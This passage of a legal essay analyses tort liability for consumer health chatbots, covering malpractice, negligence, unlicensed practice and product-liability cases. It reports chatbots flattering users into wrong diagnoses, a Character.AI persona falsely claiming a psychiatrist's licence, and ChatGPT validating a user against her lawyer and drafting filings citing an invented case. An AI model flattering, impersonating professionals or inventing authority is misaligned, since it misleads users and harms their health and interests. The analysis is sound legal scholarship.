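If a court accepts a doctor's or nurse's standard, the free chatbot's answer probably fails it. The developer would argue that a doctor could have examined her or asked more questions. But she had already mentioned the warning sign, and a competent telephone nurse would have acted on it. Her lawyer would call an emergency physician as an expert witness, who could rely on published guidelines. Under the Restatement, departing from a guideline does not by itself prove a breach, because guidelines often recommend more than competence requires.

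The linked product does worse, since it also had the record of her mother's death. Even the chatbot that refused might fail, if the court got that far, because a nurse who declines to diagnose a caller can still tell her to call an ambulance. Winters's case is less clear, since the emergency staff who saw him were not alarmed either. Experts could disagree about when his symptoms first called for urgent tests, but advice to stay in a recliner for weeks would be hard to defend.

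### What malpractice status would change

Malpractice claims are often subject to rules that protect defendants. The Restatement requires a qualified expert to establish the breach, unless the provider admits it, the error is obvious from common knowledge, or the accident is of a kind that ordinarily implies negligence. Nikolic cites the Restatement's observation that medical defendants usually find experts more easily than patients do. Many states also require the claimant to get a supportive expert opinion before or soon after filing. A claimant suing over a chatbot might need both a doctor and a software engineer anyway, so requiring expert evidence would add less expense than in a simple injury case.

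California also gives patients less time to sue. A person with an ordinary injury has two years, but a patient suing a health care provider has one year from when she discovers the injury, or should have discovered it, and no more than three years from the injury itself, with a few exceptions. Winters collapsed on 13 July 2025 and filed his suit on 22 July 2026, one year and nine days later. Because he is suing OpenAI, he can rely on the two-year limit. A doctor would have asked the judge to dismiss the case as late, and Winters would have had to argue that he learned the cause of his collapse only afterwards.

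The largest difference is that California has, since 1975, capped what a malpractice claimant can recover for noneconomic losses such as pain and suffering. In 2026 the cap is $470,000 if the patient survives and $650,000 if the patient dies. Medical bills and lost earnings have no cap. Suppose a jury valued the woman's pain and suffering at $2 million. If a licensed hospital were solely to blame, it would owe her $470,000 of that, while a developer not covered by the cap would owe all of it.

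An unlicensed company almost certainly cannot claim the cap. The statute protects a "health care provider", which it defines by reference to state licences, and covers only services within the scope of the provider's licence. California's supreme court read the cap broadly in *Lopez v. Ledesma* (2022), applying it to physician assistants who had worked with almost no supervision, but those assistants held licences and had formal agreements with supervising doctors. OpenAI would also find it hard to claim a protection meant for licensed providers while maintaining that ChatGPT does not practise medicine.

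The hospital in the headache case does hold a licence. In *Flores v. Presbyterian Intercommunity Hospital* (2016), the same court treated a collapsed bed rail as professional negligence because raising the rail had been part of the patient's care. That decision concerned the time limit, but the cap uses the same definition. Telling patients how urgently they need help is at least as close to medical care as raising a bed rail. The cap could therefore apply to the hospital, which would give the woman's lawyer a reason to put most of the blame on the developer. If legislators extend malpractice liability to chatbots, as DeVerna and colleagues propose, they will have to decide whether the cap should also apply.

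Classifying the claim as malpractice would help the claimant in other ways. Doctors generally cannot make patients sign away the right to sue for negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's supreme court refused to enforce a release that a patient had signed on admission to a hospital. A similar rule could defeat a waiver in a chatbot's terms of service. Some states also allow damages for losing a chance of a better outcome, mostly in medical cases.

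### Ordinary negligence and negligent undertaking

A claimant can avoid the argument about doctors by pleading ordinary negligence, as Winters and the parents of Nelson do. This claim concerns the company's decisions rather than the software's qualifications. California law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, and judges create exceptions only for clear reasons of policy. In the complaint that Tech Justice Law helped file, Winters's lawyers argue that a reasonable technology company in OpenAI's position would have tested the model comprehensively and built in "hard stops" for conversations involving medical care.

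Negligent undertaking is a narrower form of negligence that addresses the objection that nobody has to rescue a stranger. Under the usual American rule, someone who undertakes a service he should recognise as necessary for another person's safety must perform it with reasonable care, even for free. He is liable for physical harm if his carelessness increased the danger or if the other person relied on him.

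The fact that the woman's plan was free is therefore no defence to her claim. She relied on the answer by lying down, and she may have been worse off than if she had never asked. The developer would argue that supplying text on every subject is different from undertaking to look after someone's health. Its advertising weakens that argument for the linked product, especially if the developer has promised that the product will recognise urgent symptoms. The rule helps a user of the refusing chatbot much less, unless she can show that the refusal persuaded her to stop looking for help.

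The same rule applies to the claims against Sam Altman. A chief executive is not liable for a company's products merely because he runs the company. The claimants must prove that he personally took charge of the safety work and that his haste made users less safe. If the evidence shows only that he approved a launch date others had recommended, the claims will probably fail.

Under a related rule, people can be liable for carelessly giving false information that leads to physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that had carried the *Good Housekeeping* magazine seal of approval. A California appeal court let her sue the magazine's publisher, although it had neither made nor sold the shoes. The woman in the headache case could similarly argue that the company vouched for its chatbot's answers. But developers don't endorse individual answers the way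 the publisher had endorsed a particular product.

### The duties of pharmacists

Pharmacists are a closer comparison to consumer AI systems than doctors are. They advise people they do not examine, often using a computer record. Many American courts hold that pharmacists have no general duty to warn customers about a drug's risks, because that is the prescribing doctor's job, but several courts have found a duty in particular circumstances.

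In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), a Pennsylvania woman used too much of a headache medicine because its instructions did not state a maximum. The pharmacy argued that it had simply filled the prescription, but the jury put 65 per cent of the blame on it. The appeal court held that a pharmacist who sees inadequate instructions on a prescription must check with the doctor or make sure the patient understands. The judges wrote that each member of a health care team has a duty "to be, to a limited extent, his brother's keeper". A chatbot's developer would argue that it is not part of such a team and so does not have this duty.

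The Illinois Supreme Court's decision in *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002) fits the linked product well. The pharmacy's computer held a record of Heidi Happel's allergy to a class of painkillers, but she received one of them without a warning and had an allergic reaction. The court weighed how foreseeable and how likely the injury was against the burden of preventing it and the consequences of imposing that burden. It found a narrow duty to warn, since the pharmacy already had the information and needed only to tell her or telephone her doctor. The linked product likewise had the woman's blood pressure and family history, and could have warned her in one more sentence. The free chatbot had less information, but it did have her description of the headache.

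In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), the Indiana Supreme Court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug when the customer is using it up unreasonably faster than the doctor prescribed. By analogy, a chatbot with a memory might have to respond to a pattern across conversations, even if no single conversation would be alarming. This argument would help Nelson's parents, who allege that ChatGPT had recorded his severe substance use disorder, but not a woman who asked one question.

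In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), the highest court in Massachusetts accepted that a pharmacy has no general duty to warn. But CVS had chosen to give its customer a leaflet of side effects, and the leaflet omitted a serious one that he then suffered. The court upheld a $357,000 verdict because he could reasonably have taken the list as complete, and CVS, having chosen to provide warnings, had to do so with care. A chatbot that lists the common causes of a headache but omits a fatal one is open to the same criticism. The ruling also gives cautious developers a reason to keep their chatbots from giving health information at all.

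All these defendants were pharmacies that supplied the drug, and none of the decisions binds a court in California. *Happel* is probably the most useful to claimants, because its reasoning depends more on information and cost than on the pharmacist's professional status.

### From a missing licence to negligence per se

Winters's lawyers begin their licensing argument with section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code, which makes it a crime to practise medicine without a certificate and also covers anyone who "diagnoses" a physical or mental condition. They say OpenAI broke this law because ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia and designed a recovery plan. OpenAI will reply that a program predicting text does not diagnose anyone. That reply is stronger when the program lists possible causes than when it gives one man months of advice about his illness. The answer "probably a migraine"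 in the headache case falls between the two.

They also rely on section 4999.9, which the legislature added through AB 489. It extends existing restrictions on medical titles to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. It also forbids terms, letters or phrases in a system's advertising or functions that imply its advice comes from a licensed human. The section took effect after Winters's collapse, and it would fit his case poorly even if it had been in force. His lawyers point to ChatGPT's confident manner and its use of his medical history, but they do not quote it claiming to be a doctor, and Winters knew he was using software.

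The next step is negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety statute can prove carelessness. Section 669 of California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant failed to take due care if the claimant proves four things:

1. The defendant violated a statute or similar public rule.
2. The violation caused the injury.
3. The injury resulted from the kind of event that the statute was designed to prevent.
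4. The claimant belongs to the group that the statute was designed to protect.

Winters's lawyers have to prove the four elements separately for each section. The last two are fairly easy for section 2052, since the state licenses doctors to protect the public from incompetent treatment. If the lawyers prove all four, the court presumes that OpenAI failed to take care. OpenAI can rebut the presumption by proving that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done. Shifting the burden of proof to OpenAI matters because the company holds most of the records of its own testing.

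California has a safe harbour that protects some unlicensed practitioners from liability if they meet stated conditions. They must tell clients that they have no licence, and they lose the protection if they recommend stopping a prescribed drug or diagnose and treat people in ways that risk serious harm. Winters's lawyers write in the complaint that OpenAI "did not" do either of the last two things, but they evidently mean that its conduct disqualified it. Wan's parents could use the condition on prescribed drugs more directly, since they allege that ChatGPT planned their daughter's withdrawal from her medicine.

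### Why a licence may not matter

The second element of section 669 is the hardest for Winters, for a reason New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, gave in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926). A chiropractor with no medical licence had treated a woman who became paralysed, and the trial judge let the jury treat the missing licence as evidence of negligence. The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial. It reasoned that if the chiropractor had used proper skill, his lack of a licence had not injured her. If he had not, the cause was his lack of skill, which she had to prove.

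This reasoning is a problem for the claimant in the headache case, because a licensed doctor who gave the same advice to rest in a dark room would have caused the same injury. Winters's lawyers can answer that licensing exists to ensure that advisers are trained, and that a trained adviser would have sent the patient to hospital. But to show that, they need medical experts to explain what a competent adviser would have done, which is most of what they would have to prove without the statute.

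*Brown* also helps claimants, because the court said that the chiropractor had to meet the professional standards of those who offer treatment lawfully. New York's legislature later reversed the rest of the decision for unlicensed medicine, so a missing licence now counts there as initial evidence of negligence if the treatment contributed to an injury. California's courts may follow or reject *Brown*'s reasoning on licensing, but section 669 requires a causal link either way.

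### The parallel case about legal advice

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a federal court in Chicago is considering whether a chatbot's developer can be liable for practising law without a licence. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life and signed away any further claims. According to The National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026), Nippon Life alleges that she later showed ChatGPT a letter from her lawyer and asked whether he was gaslighting her. The insurer says that ChatGPT agreed he was, and that she dismissed him and used ChatGPT to draft at least 44 court filings, one of which cited an invented case. Nippon Life sued in March 2026, alleging unlicensed practice, interference with the settlement and abuse of process. It seeks $300,000 for its losses and $10 million in punitive damages.

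In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that responsibility lies with the people who misuse ChatGPT (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). The motion was still pending on 9 October, according to Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026). Kalish sees a tension between OpenAI's praise of ChatGPT for widening access to justice and its argument that a program predicting words cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon Life's claims require. Nippon Life answers that the relevant intent is OpenAI's own, as shown by the way the company trained the model.

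The health claimants can avoid that dispute because negligence does not require intent. They also used ChatGPT themselves and suffered physical harm, whereas Nippon Life is a third party that spent money on lawyers. A ruling on unlicensed practice could still influence their cases, though perhaps less than the publicity suggests. A 1917 Illinois statute forbids corporations to provide legal services, and Kalish calls it the obvious fit, but Nippon Life relied instead on a nineteenth-century act aimed at unlicensed individuals. If OpenAI wins, that choice of statute may be the reason.

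Nippon Life also cites an October 2024 change to OpenAI's policies that barred users from relying on ChatGPT for legal advice. It argues that the change proves OpenAI foresaw the danger and responded by adding a contract term without changing the software. A health claimant could make the same argument about the ban on unsupervised medical advice. Escher and Elliott (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, offer some support for this argument, though they did not test medical questions. They tested 23 models dating from 2023 onwards and found that newer ones increasingly do work that courts reserve for lawyers and less often tell users with serious problems to consult a lawyer. They attribute the shift to decisions inside AI companies.

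### Chatbots that claim to hold a licence

State officials have an easier case when a chatbot claims to be a doctor. *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* (Athni, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 under the state's Medical Practice Act. The state alleges that a character called Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, gave a false Pennsylvania licence number and offered to assess whether medication could help a depressed patient. The act lets the state seek a court order without proving that anyone was harmed, so Pennsylvania avoids the causation problem in *Brown*.

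The company can point out that a user created Emilie. One lawyer told Law360 that the case raises the question of how far a developer must police what its users do. Another, Rachel Sher, said the court will have to decide whether the chatbot was meant to give medical advice or more general guidance. Mondaq's *No AI Law No Problem*, written while the case was unresolved, notes that medical licensing laws usually do not depend on the technology involved. Other states could therefore bring similar cases without waiting for new legislation.

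Oregon has passed a law barring AI systems from using the title of nurse, and Tennessee has barred them from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. In Congress, the proposed CHATBOT Act would bar AI systems from impersonating any licensed professional. Athni also describes a dispute in Utah, which let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew routine prescriptions. Doctronic markets its system as an AI doctor but states that it does not practise medicine. The state's medical licensing board objected that renewals require clinical judgement and recommended suspending the programme.

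*Don't let AI chatbots pretend to be doctors and lawyers* (2026), an opinion article in City & State, argues that a chatbot should face the same liability as a person who gives dangerous advice while falsely claiming to hold a licence. Neither that rule nor laws about professional titles would help the woman in the headache case, because her chatbot never claimed to be a doctor.

New York's bill S7263 may go further. As State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced it, the bill bars a chatbot's owner from letting it give any substantive response that would be criminal unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Politics at NYU's *To protect consumers, regulate AI chatbots* (2026) describes the bill more narrowly, as a ban on giving advice while impersonating a licensed professional. But the bill's wording could cover a chatbot that says "probably a migraine" even if it identifies itself as software.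 The owner could not escape liability just by telling users that they were talking to a machine. Legislators were advancing the bill in March 2026, when *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* noted that it would let affected users sue. They could recover their actual losses, so the woman would still have to prove how much of her injury came from the day she waited.

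## Is a chatbot's answer a product?

The strict liability claims brought by Scott Winters and the parents of Samuel Nelson depend on whether ChatGPT, or anything it writes, is a product. If it is a service or an idea, they have to prove negligence, and so would the woman in the headache case. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that OpenAI's filings in the coordinated California cases describe ChatGPT as a "software based service". It says the outcome could depend on that description, though the negligence claims could survive it.

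### The definition

Section 19 of the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", which roughly means movable goods that someone puts on the market. Other things, such as electricity, can count if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Services do not count, and the commentary gives medical and legal help as examples.

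A chatbot is intangible, so a claimant has to argue that it is like goods. The developer builds one model, markets it to the public and supplies the same version to millions of people, which supports her argument. But the chatbot writes each answer on request for one person, as a nurse on a telephone advice line would. Jamie Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, expects developers to compare their health tools to a triage or advisory service. The Restatement doesn't settle whether software is a product. Its commentary notes that commercial law treats mass-marketed software as goods and software written for a single customer as a service. That distinction helps a user of the free chatbot more than a user of the hospital chatbot, which the hospital has adapted for its own patients.

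The distinction between products and services is awkward for both sides. When Winters accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, he describes ChatGPT as providing medical care, which is a service, but his product claims require it to be a product. Claimants may plead inconsistent theories at the start of a case, but he will eventually have to explain to a jury what ChatGPT was. OpenAI may escape strict liability by calling ChatGPT a service, but this could strengthen the comparison with nurses and pharmacists in a negligence claim.

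California's courts rely on the older restatement, from 1965, which lists examples such as cars, tyres and insecticides but never defines "product", so judges there have more freedom than section 19 of the newer one would give them. European Union legislators have settled the question by including software in their definition.

### A mushroom guide and a flight chart

In 1988 two enthusiasts picked and ate wild mushrooms after checking them against *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, G.P. Putnam's Sons, alleging that the book gave misleading descriptions of the deadliest species. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court applying California law ruled for the publisher (Sneed, 1991).

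Sneed reasoned that the paper and print of a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets may be a product, but the ideas in it are not. He accepted the usual arguments for strict liability, that sellers can best bear the cost of accidents and that injured people struggle to prove fault. But he thought that liability without fault could deter people from sharing ideas at all. The mushroom hunters proposed limiting strict liability to books that give instructions for dangerous activities. Sneed called that limit "illusory" because ideas of many kinds lead to action. His notes list earlier failed lawsuits over published health advice, including cases about a nursing student who tried a constipation remedy from her textbook and a reader who died from complications of a diet.

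He also rejected the negligence claim, holding that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books. This holding should help a developer less. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British publisher and neither wrote nor edited the text, whereas a developer's own model generates the answer.

The mushroom hunters' better argument relied on decisions about Jeppesen, a company that publishes charts for pilots. In four cases between 1981 and 1985, courts had held that such charts were products. In *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1985), a California appeal court applied strict liability to a chart that left out the highest land near a landing site. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the mistake was in a government landing procedure that Jeppesen had turned into a chart, and Jeppesen was still liable. A developer that blames a wrong answer on its training data would have to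 show how its situation differs from Jeppesen's in *Brocklesby*.

Sneed compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use one. A compass can injure its owner by exploding, or by malfunctioning and leading him over a cliff. He added that software which "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be a product too, although the decision did not depend on that remark. The Restatement's commentary expresses reservations about the chart cases and favors treating a false chart as a misrepresentation.

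A health chatbot resembles the mushroom guide in its subject matter and ordinary prose, but people use it more like a chart. The mushroom hunters had to compare each specimen with the descriptions and decide for themselves. The woman with the headache described her symptoms and received a conclusion about her case, but could not see how the chatbot had reached it. The developer would point out that a chart records measured facts, while "probably a migraine" is a judgement about probability. It is easier to show that the advice on urgency was wrong, and telling her to wait is an error much like leaving a mountain off a chart. If she had asked how people live with migraine, the answer would have been closer to a book chapter.

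*Winter* is better known, but it is a federal court's reading of California law and does not bind the state's judges. *Fluor* binds California's trial courts, at least on charts, so lawyers for Winters and Nelson's parents have good reason to start with it.

### Three approaches to software

Lanphear finds three approaches in recent decisions. Some judges examine each challenged feature separately, some treat the whole app as a product, and some distinguish an app's design from its content.

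Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers examined features separately in a large group of cases that accuse Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube of addicting children. In her *Order granting and denying in part* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), she rejected both sides' "all or nothing" arguments. She found that the platforms had not shown they were purely services, and that the claimants could not show an app was a product by pointing out that the companies employ "product managers" or by comparing a download to buying a container in a shop. She then looked for a physical counterpart to each feature. Parental controls, for instance, resemble the locks on medicine bottles and televisions, so the claims about them could continue.

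Gonzalez Rogers's ruling offers less guidance on generated answers than it might appear to, because she never decided whether software that chooses what information to show someone is a product. Lanphear counts algorithmic content delivery among the features that survived, but Gonzalez Rogers had already used section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for other people's posts, to dismiss the challenge to recommendation algorithms.

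Gonzalez Rogers also had to address *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), which is closer to the headache case. New Jersey's courts used a statistical model to help decide which defendants to release before trial, and one of those released killed a man. A federal appeals court held that the model was not a product, partly because "information, guidance, ideas, and recommendations" are not products. Gonzalez Rogers distinguished *Rodgers* because nobody had sold the model commercially and because recommendations were no longer at issue in her case. Only the first distinction fits the headache case, since a consumer health chatbot is commercial but the woman's complaint is about a recommendation.

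To use this approach, she would have to name a missing feature. The obvious candidate is an emergency check that recognises warning signs and tells the user to call an ambulance before the chatbot discusses anything else. A comparable feature in a physical product could be the alert that a home blood pressure monitor displays at a dangerous reading.

In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), a magistrate judge in Florida recommended treating the whole dating app as a product because the company had designed it, marketed it, distributed it worldwide and made money from it. Lanphear remarks that the same is true of books and newspapers. This approach would make the free chatbot a product with little further argument, but it would be hard to reconcile with *Winter*. It also has little authority, since the district judge never adopted the recommendation and the parties agreed to end the case.

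The separation of design from content comes from cases such as *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022). A Lyft driver hit the claimant, who alleged that Lyft's app had distracted the driver by training him to keep checking it. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app rather than from the ideas or information in it. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) find similar claims in newer suits against Google and OpenAI. The most influential use of the distinction so far is in a case involving Character.AI.

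### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and to one presented as a licensed therapist. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. A human therapist who did not know about the chatbot blamed social media for his problems. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. He found it five days later, exchanged loving messages with one of the characters and then killed himself.

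Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where the founders had worked on similar models. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence, arguing that Character.AI is a service and that the First Amendment protects its output. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims to continue (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, 2025).

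Conway accepted that courts do not generally treat words and ideas as products. Some of Garcia's allegations were about content, such as sexual messages and remarks about suicide. Others were about design: the app did not check ages, lacked reporting tools, gave users no way to exclude indecent content and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", and that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

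The defendants' free speech argument relied mainly on the users' right to receive what the chatbot writes. Conway let them invoke that right, as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller invoke the rights of its customers. But she said they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the chatbot to video games, which the First Amendment protects, without showing that its output communicates ideas as games do. She also drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in a 2024 case about social media, which was whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company hands decisions to an AI system. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", so she could still change her mind after seeing evidence.

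This reasoning also bears on whether a chatbot's answer is a product. Sneed excluded the contents of books because they were "pure thought and expression". Garcia argued that the chatbot works like a parrot, producing predicted responses without understanding them, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. If its output expresses nobody's thoughts, a court has less reason to extend Sneed's exclusion to it. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks Conway was plainly wrong to question whether the output is speech, because stringing words together is what speech means. In his view, she could have asked only who the speaker was.

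Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and helped integrate it. A component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially took part in integrating the component and the integration made the finished product defective. This rule could apply to the developer behind the hospital chatbot even though the chatbot carries the hospital's name. Goldman worries that it could make every company that licenses out a language model strictly liable for what others build with it. Conway's order is narrower, because she said that merely using technology similar to Google's would not have been enough.

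In July 2025 Conway refused to certify the ruling for an early appeal (National Law Review). A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with the company, its founders and Google. The same defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The filings disclosed no terms and no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). No jury heard the evidence, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her order does not bind judges elsewhere, though they can follow it if they find it persuasive.

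### Since Garcia

Later decisions about generative AI have addressed other issues. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to make a suit over a man who had used ChatGPT and killed his mother and himself wait for related state cases. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In July another judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's claim that Google's AI had produced false statements about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That suit is about content, but Starbuck is suing for defamation. Sneed listed libel among the alternatives for people injured by words, so Starbuck can win without calling the statements a product.

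Companies still dispute that a chatbot's answer is a product. In May 2026 Google asked a court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that product liability does not suit a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). OpenAI has relied more on duty in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Claimants have adapted to *Garcia* by describing bad outputs as faults in a system's architecture. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) identifies this tactic in the Raine family's suit against OpenAI.

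### Design and content in the headache case

Conway's distinction is easiest to apply when a claimant can describe the defect without quoting the chatbot, such as an app's failure to check ages. The woman with the headache has no such feature to point to, because the chatbot's advice to rest and wait injured her. But its tendency to give that kind of advice came from its design, through the choices the developer made in training it.

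Goldman believes that intangible things can never be products, and he calls the line between design and content "illusory" because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The headache case supports him, because the woman has no claim without the chatbot's answer, and the better design she wants is one that would have given her a different answer. Gonzalez Rogers had earlier dismissed a suit over a Netflix series about suicide because there was no claim without the show's content. The mushroom hunters could have made a similar argument to hers by calling the publisher's checking process a design that tended to let deadly errors through. If courts accepted that argument, lawyers could redescribe almost any complaint about words as a complaint about design, and *Winter* would protect almost nobody.

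She can reply that a compass reading is also information, yet the compass is still a product, and when a false reading leads its owner into danger, the fault is in the instrument. An author chooses the sentences in a book, but nobody at the developer chose to tell this woman that she probably had a migraine. The developer's staff chose a training process that produces such answers at a certain rate. Her experts can measure that rate by giving the chatbot thousands of descriptions of dangerous headaches and counting how often it fails to recommend emergency care. If a different design would have failed less often without making the other answers worse, she has identified a defect in how the system performs. A printed book has no comparable behaviour to test, because it gives every reader the same text.

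This reply is persuasive for emergencies, where doctors agree on the right response, but much weaker when they disagree. If a chatbot recommends one reasonable diet over another, a court would have good grounds to treat the answer like a passage in a book. The reply also requires proof of a pattern, since one bad answer might be a rare accident. Developers may object that nobody can trace a particular output to specific programming, a difficulty the National Law Review also raises. Comparing the failure rates of two versions avoids some of that problem, though a court would still have to decide whether the worse version was defective.

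She has a clearer design claim over the linked product. The developer built a function to read her medical records, and it failed to take account of her mother's death from a burst artery. That is more like an instrument failing to use one of its sensors than an author expressing a mistaken opinion. The chatbot that refused told her nothing false, so the court's concern for ideas in *Winter* has less force, but the developer could argue that a product need not perform a task it openly declines. A court would probably see the hospital as providing a service through its chatbot, so she would do better to bring the strict liability claim against the developer as the maker of a component.

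*Garcia* is more useful to Winters than to her. He complains about ChatGPT's memory, its displays of sympathy and its readiness to agree with him, which resemble the human mannerisms that Conway treated as design. Those allegations do not depend on whether his diagnosis was wrong. The distinction therefore favours people who say a chatbot drew them into a long and harmful relationship over people who asked one medical question and got a dangerous answer.

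## Design defects and what safety tests can prove

Even if a court accepts that a health chatbot is a product, the woman with the headache must prove it was defective. Every user of the free plan gets the same model, so she will probably allege a design defect, meaning a danger that is built into every copy and that a better design would have reduced. California gives claimants two ways to prove a design defect, and Scott Winters's lawyers plead both.

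### What an ordinary user expects

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when it is used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The claimant does not have to propose a better design, and jurors can draw on their own experience. The woman would argue that anyone who tells a chatbot about the worst headache of her life expects it to mention that the cause could be dangerous. She did not have to know about burst arteries to expect that, since she asked because she did not know what the headache could mean.

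California's supreme court narrowed the consumer expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about a car wheel that collapsed in a collision and injured the driver's ankles. Jurors may use the test only if they know from everyday experience how safe the product should be, whatever experts think of the design. Drivers expect a car not to explode at a traffic light, but they have no settled idea of how its frame should behave in an unusual crash. A developer would argue that users also have no settled idea of how often a chatbot should recognise a rare bleed, and that most people know chatbots make mistakes.

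This defence is reasonably good for the free chatbot. It is weaker for the linked product if the developer has advertised that its models recognise urgent symptoms, because the advertising then created the expectation. The test does little to help her against the chatbot that refused, because it did what it said it would do. Winters's complaint pleads an expectation about delusions, but he could plead more simply that ordinary users do not expect a chatbot to praise a man for staying away from hospital when he is too dizzy to stand.

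### Weighing risks against benefits

Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, given the alternatives. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's supreme court told juries to consider how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users. The court also held that once the claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the burden shifts to the maker to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

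Many other states require more of the claimant. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, she must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. She does not have to build a prototype. But an alternative that would have prevented her injury is not enough if it would have introduced other dangers that are equal or greater. That condition could decide many chatbot cases, because a change to a model with hundreds of millions of users can easily help some of them and harm others.

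### The designs that claimants propose

In the complaint that Tech Justice Law helped file, Winters's lawyers object to GPT-4o's memory, displays of sympathy, flattery and "compressed context windows", which limit how much of a conversation the model can consider at once. They also fault OpenAI for not making ChatGPT end conversations during medical crises.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Winters's lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases, with one of the nine also playing the patient in every conversation. After the first diagnosis, the simulated patient insisted three times that it had a different condition, without adding any new symptoms. When that condition was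 wrong but plausible, the models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 32.1 per cent of conversations on average. The rates for the two consumer models were 10.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

This spread between models helps a claimant because it suggests that less flattery is feasible. A comparison of two related models is stronger evidence. Gemma, an open model from Google, changed its leading diagnosis in 79.2 per cent of these conversations, while a version with extra medical training did so in 48.3 per cent. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models in conversations where patients pressed for a treatment or resisted seeking care. It found that telling the models not to be sycophantic also made several of them safer, but did not end unsafe agreement.

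But a model that never accepted a patient's diagnosis would also reject correct ones, and Winters had already waited about two years for doctors to diagnose his earlier problems. Making a model less likely to adopt a patient's diagnosis may not make its answers more consistent, either. GPT-5.6 Luna switched to a third diagnosis more often than it adopted the patient's. None of this is much help to the woman with the headache, who asked once and suggested no diagnosis.

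**Limits on memory.** If ChatGPT had forgotten Winters between conversations, it could not have carried a mistaken diagnosis from one week to the next. But the same limit would make the linked product useless to the woman, whose records held her blood pressure and her mother's cause of death. A narrower alternative would let the system keep facts from medical records but discard its own earlier guesses. Winters's lawyers also have to reconcile their allegation that the model remembered too much between conversations with their allegation that it could take in too little within one.

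The lawyers allege that OpenAI's moderation software already scores every message for risk and acts when a score passes a threshold, and that ChatGPT refuses and stops when someone asks for copyrighted song lyrics. If so, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it was technically impossible to end conversations automatically. But cutting off a user with chest pain could do much more harm than refusing song lyrics, because the user may lose the only advice available at that hour.

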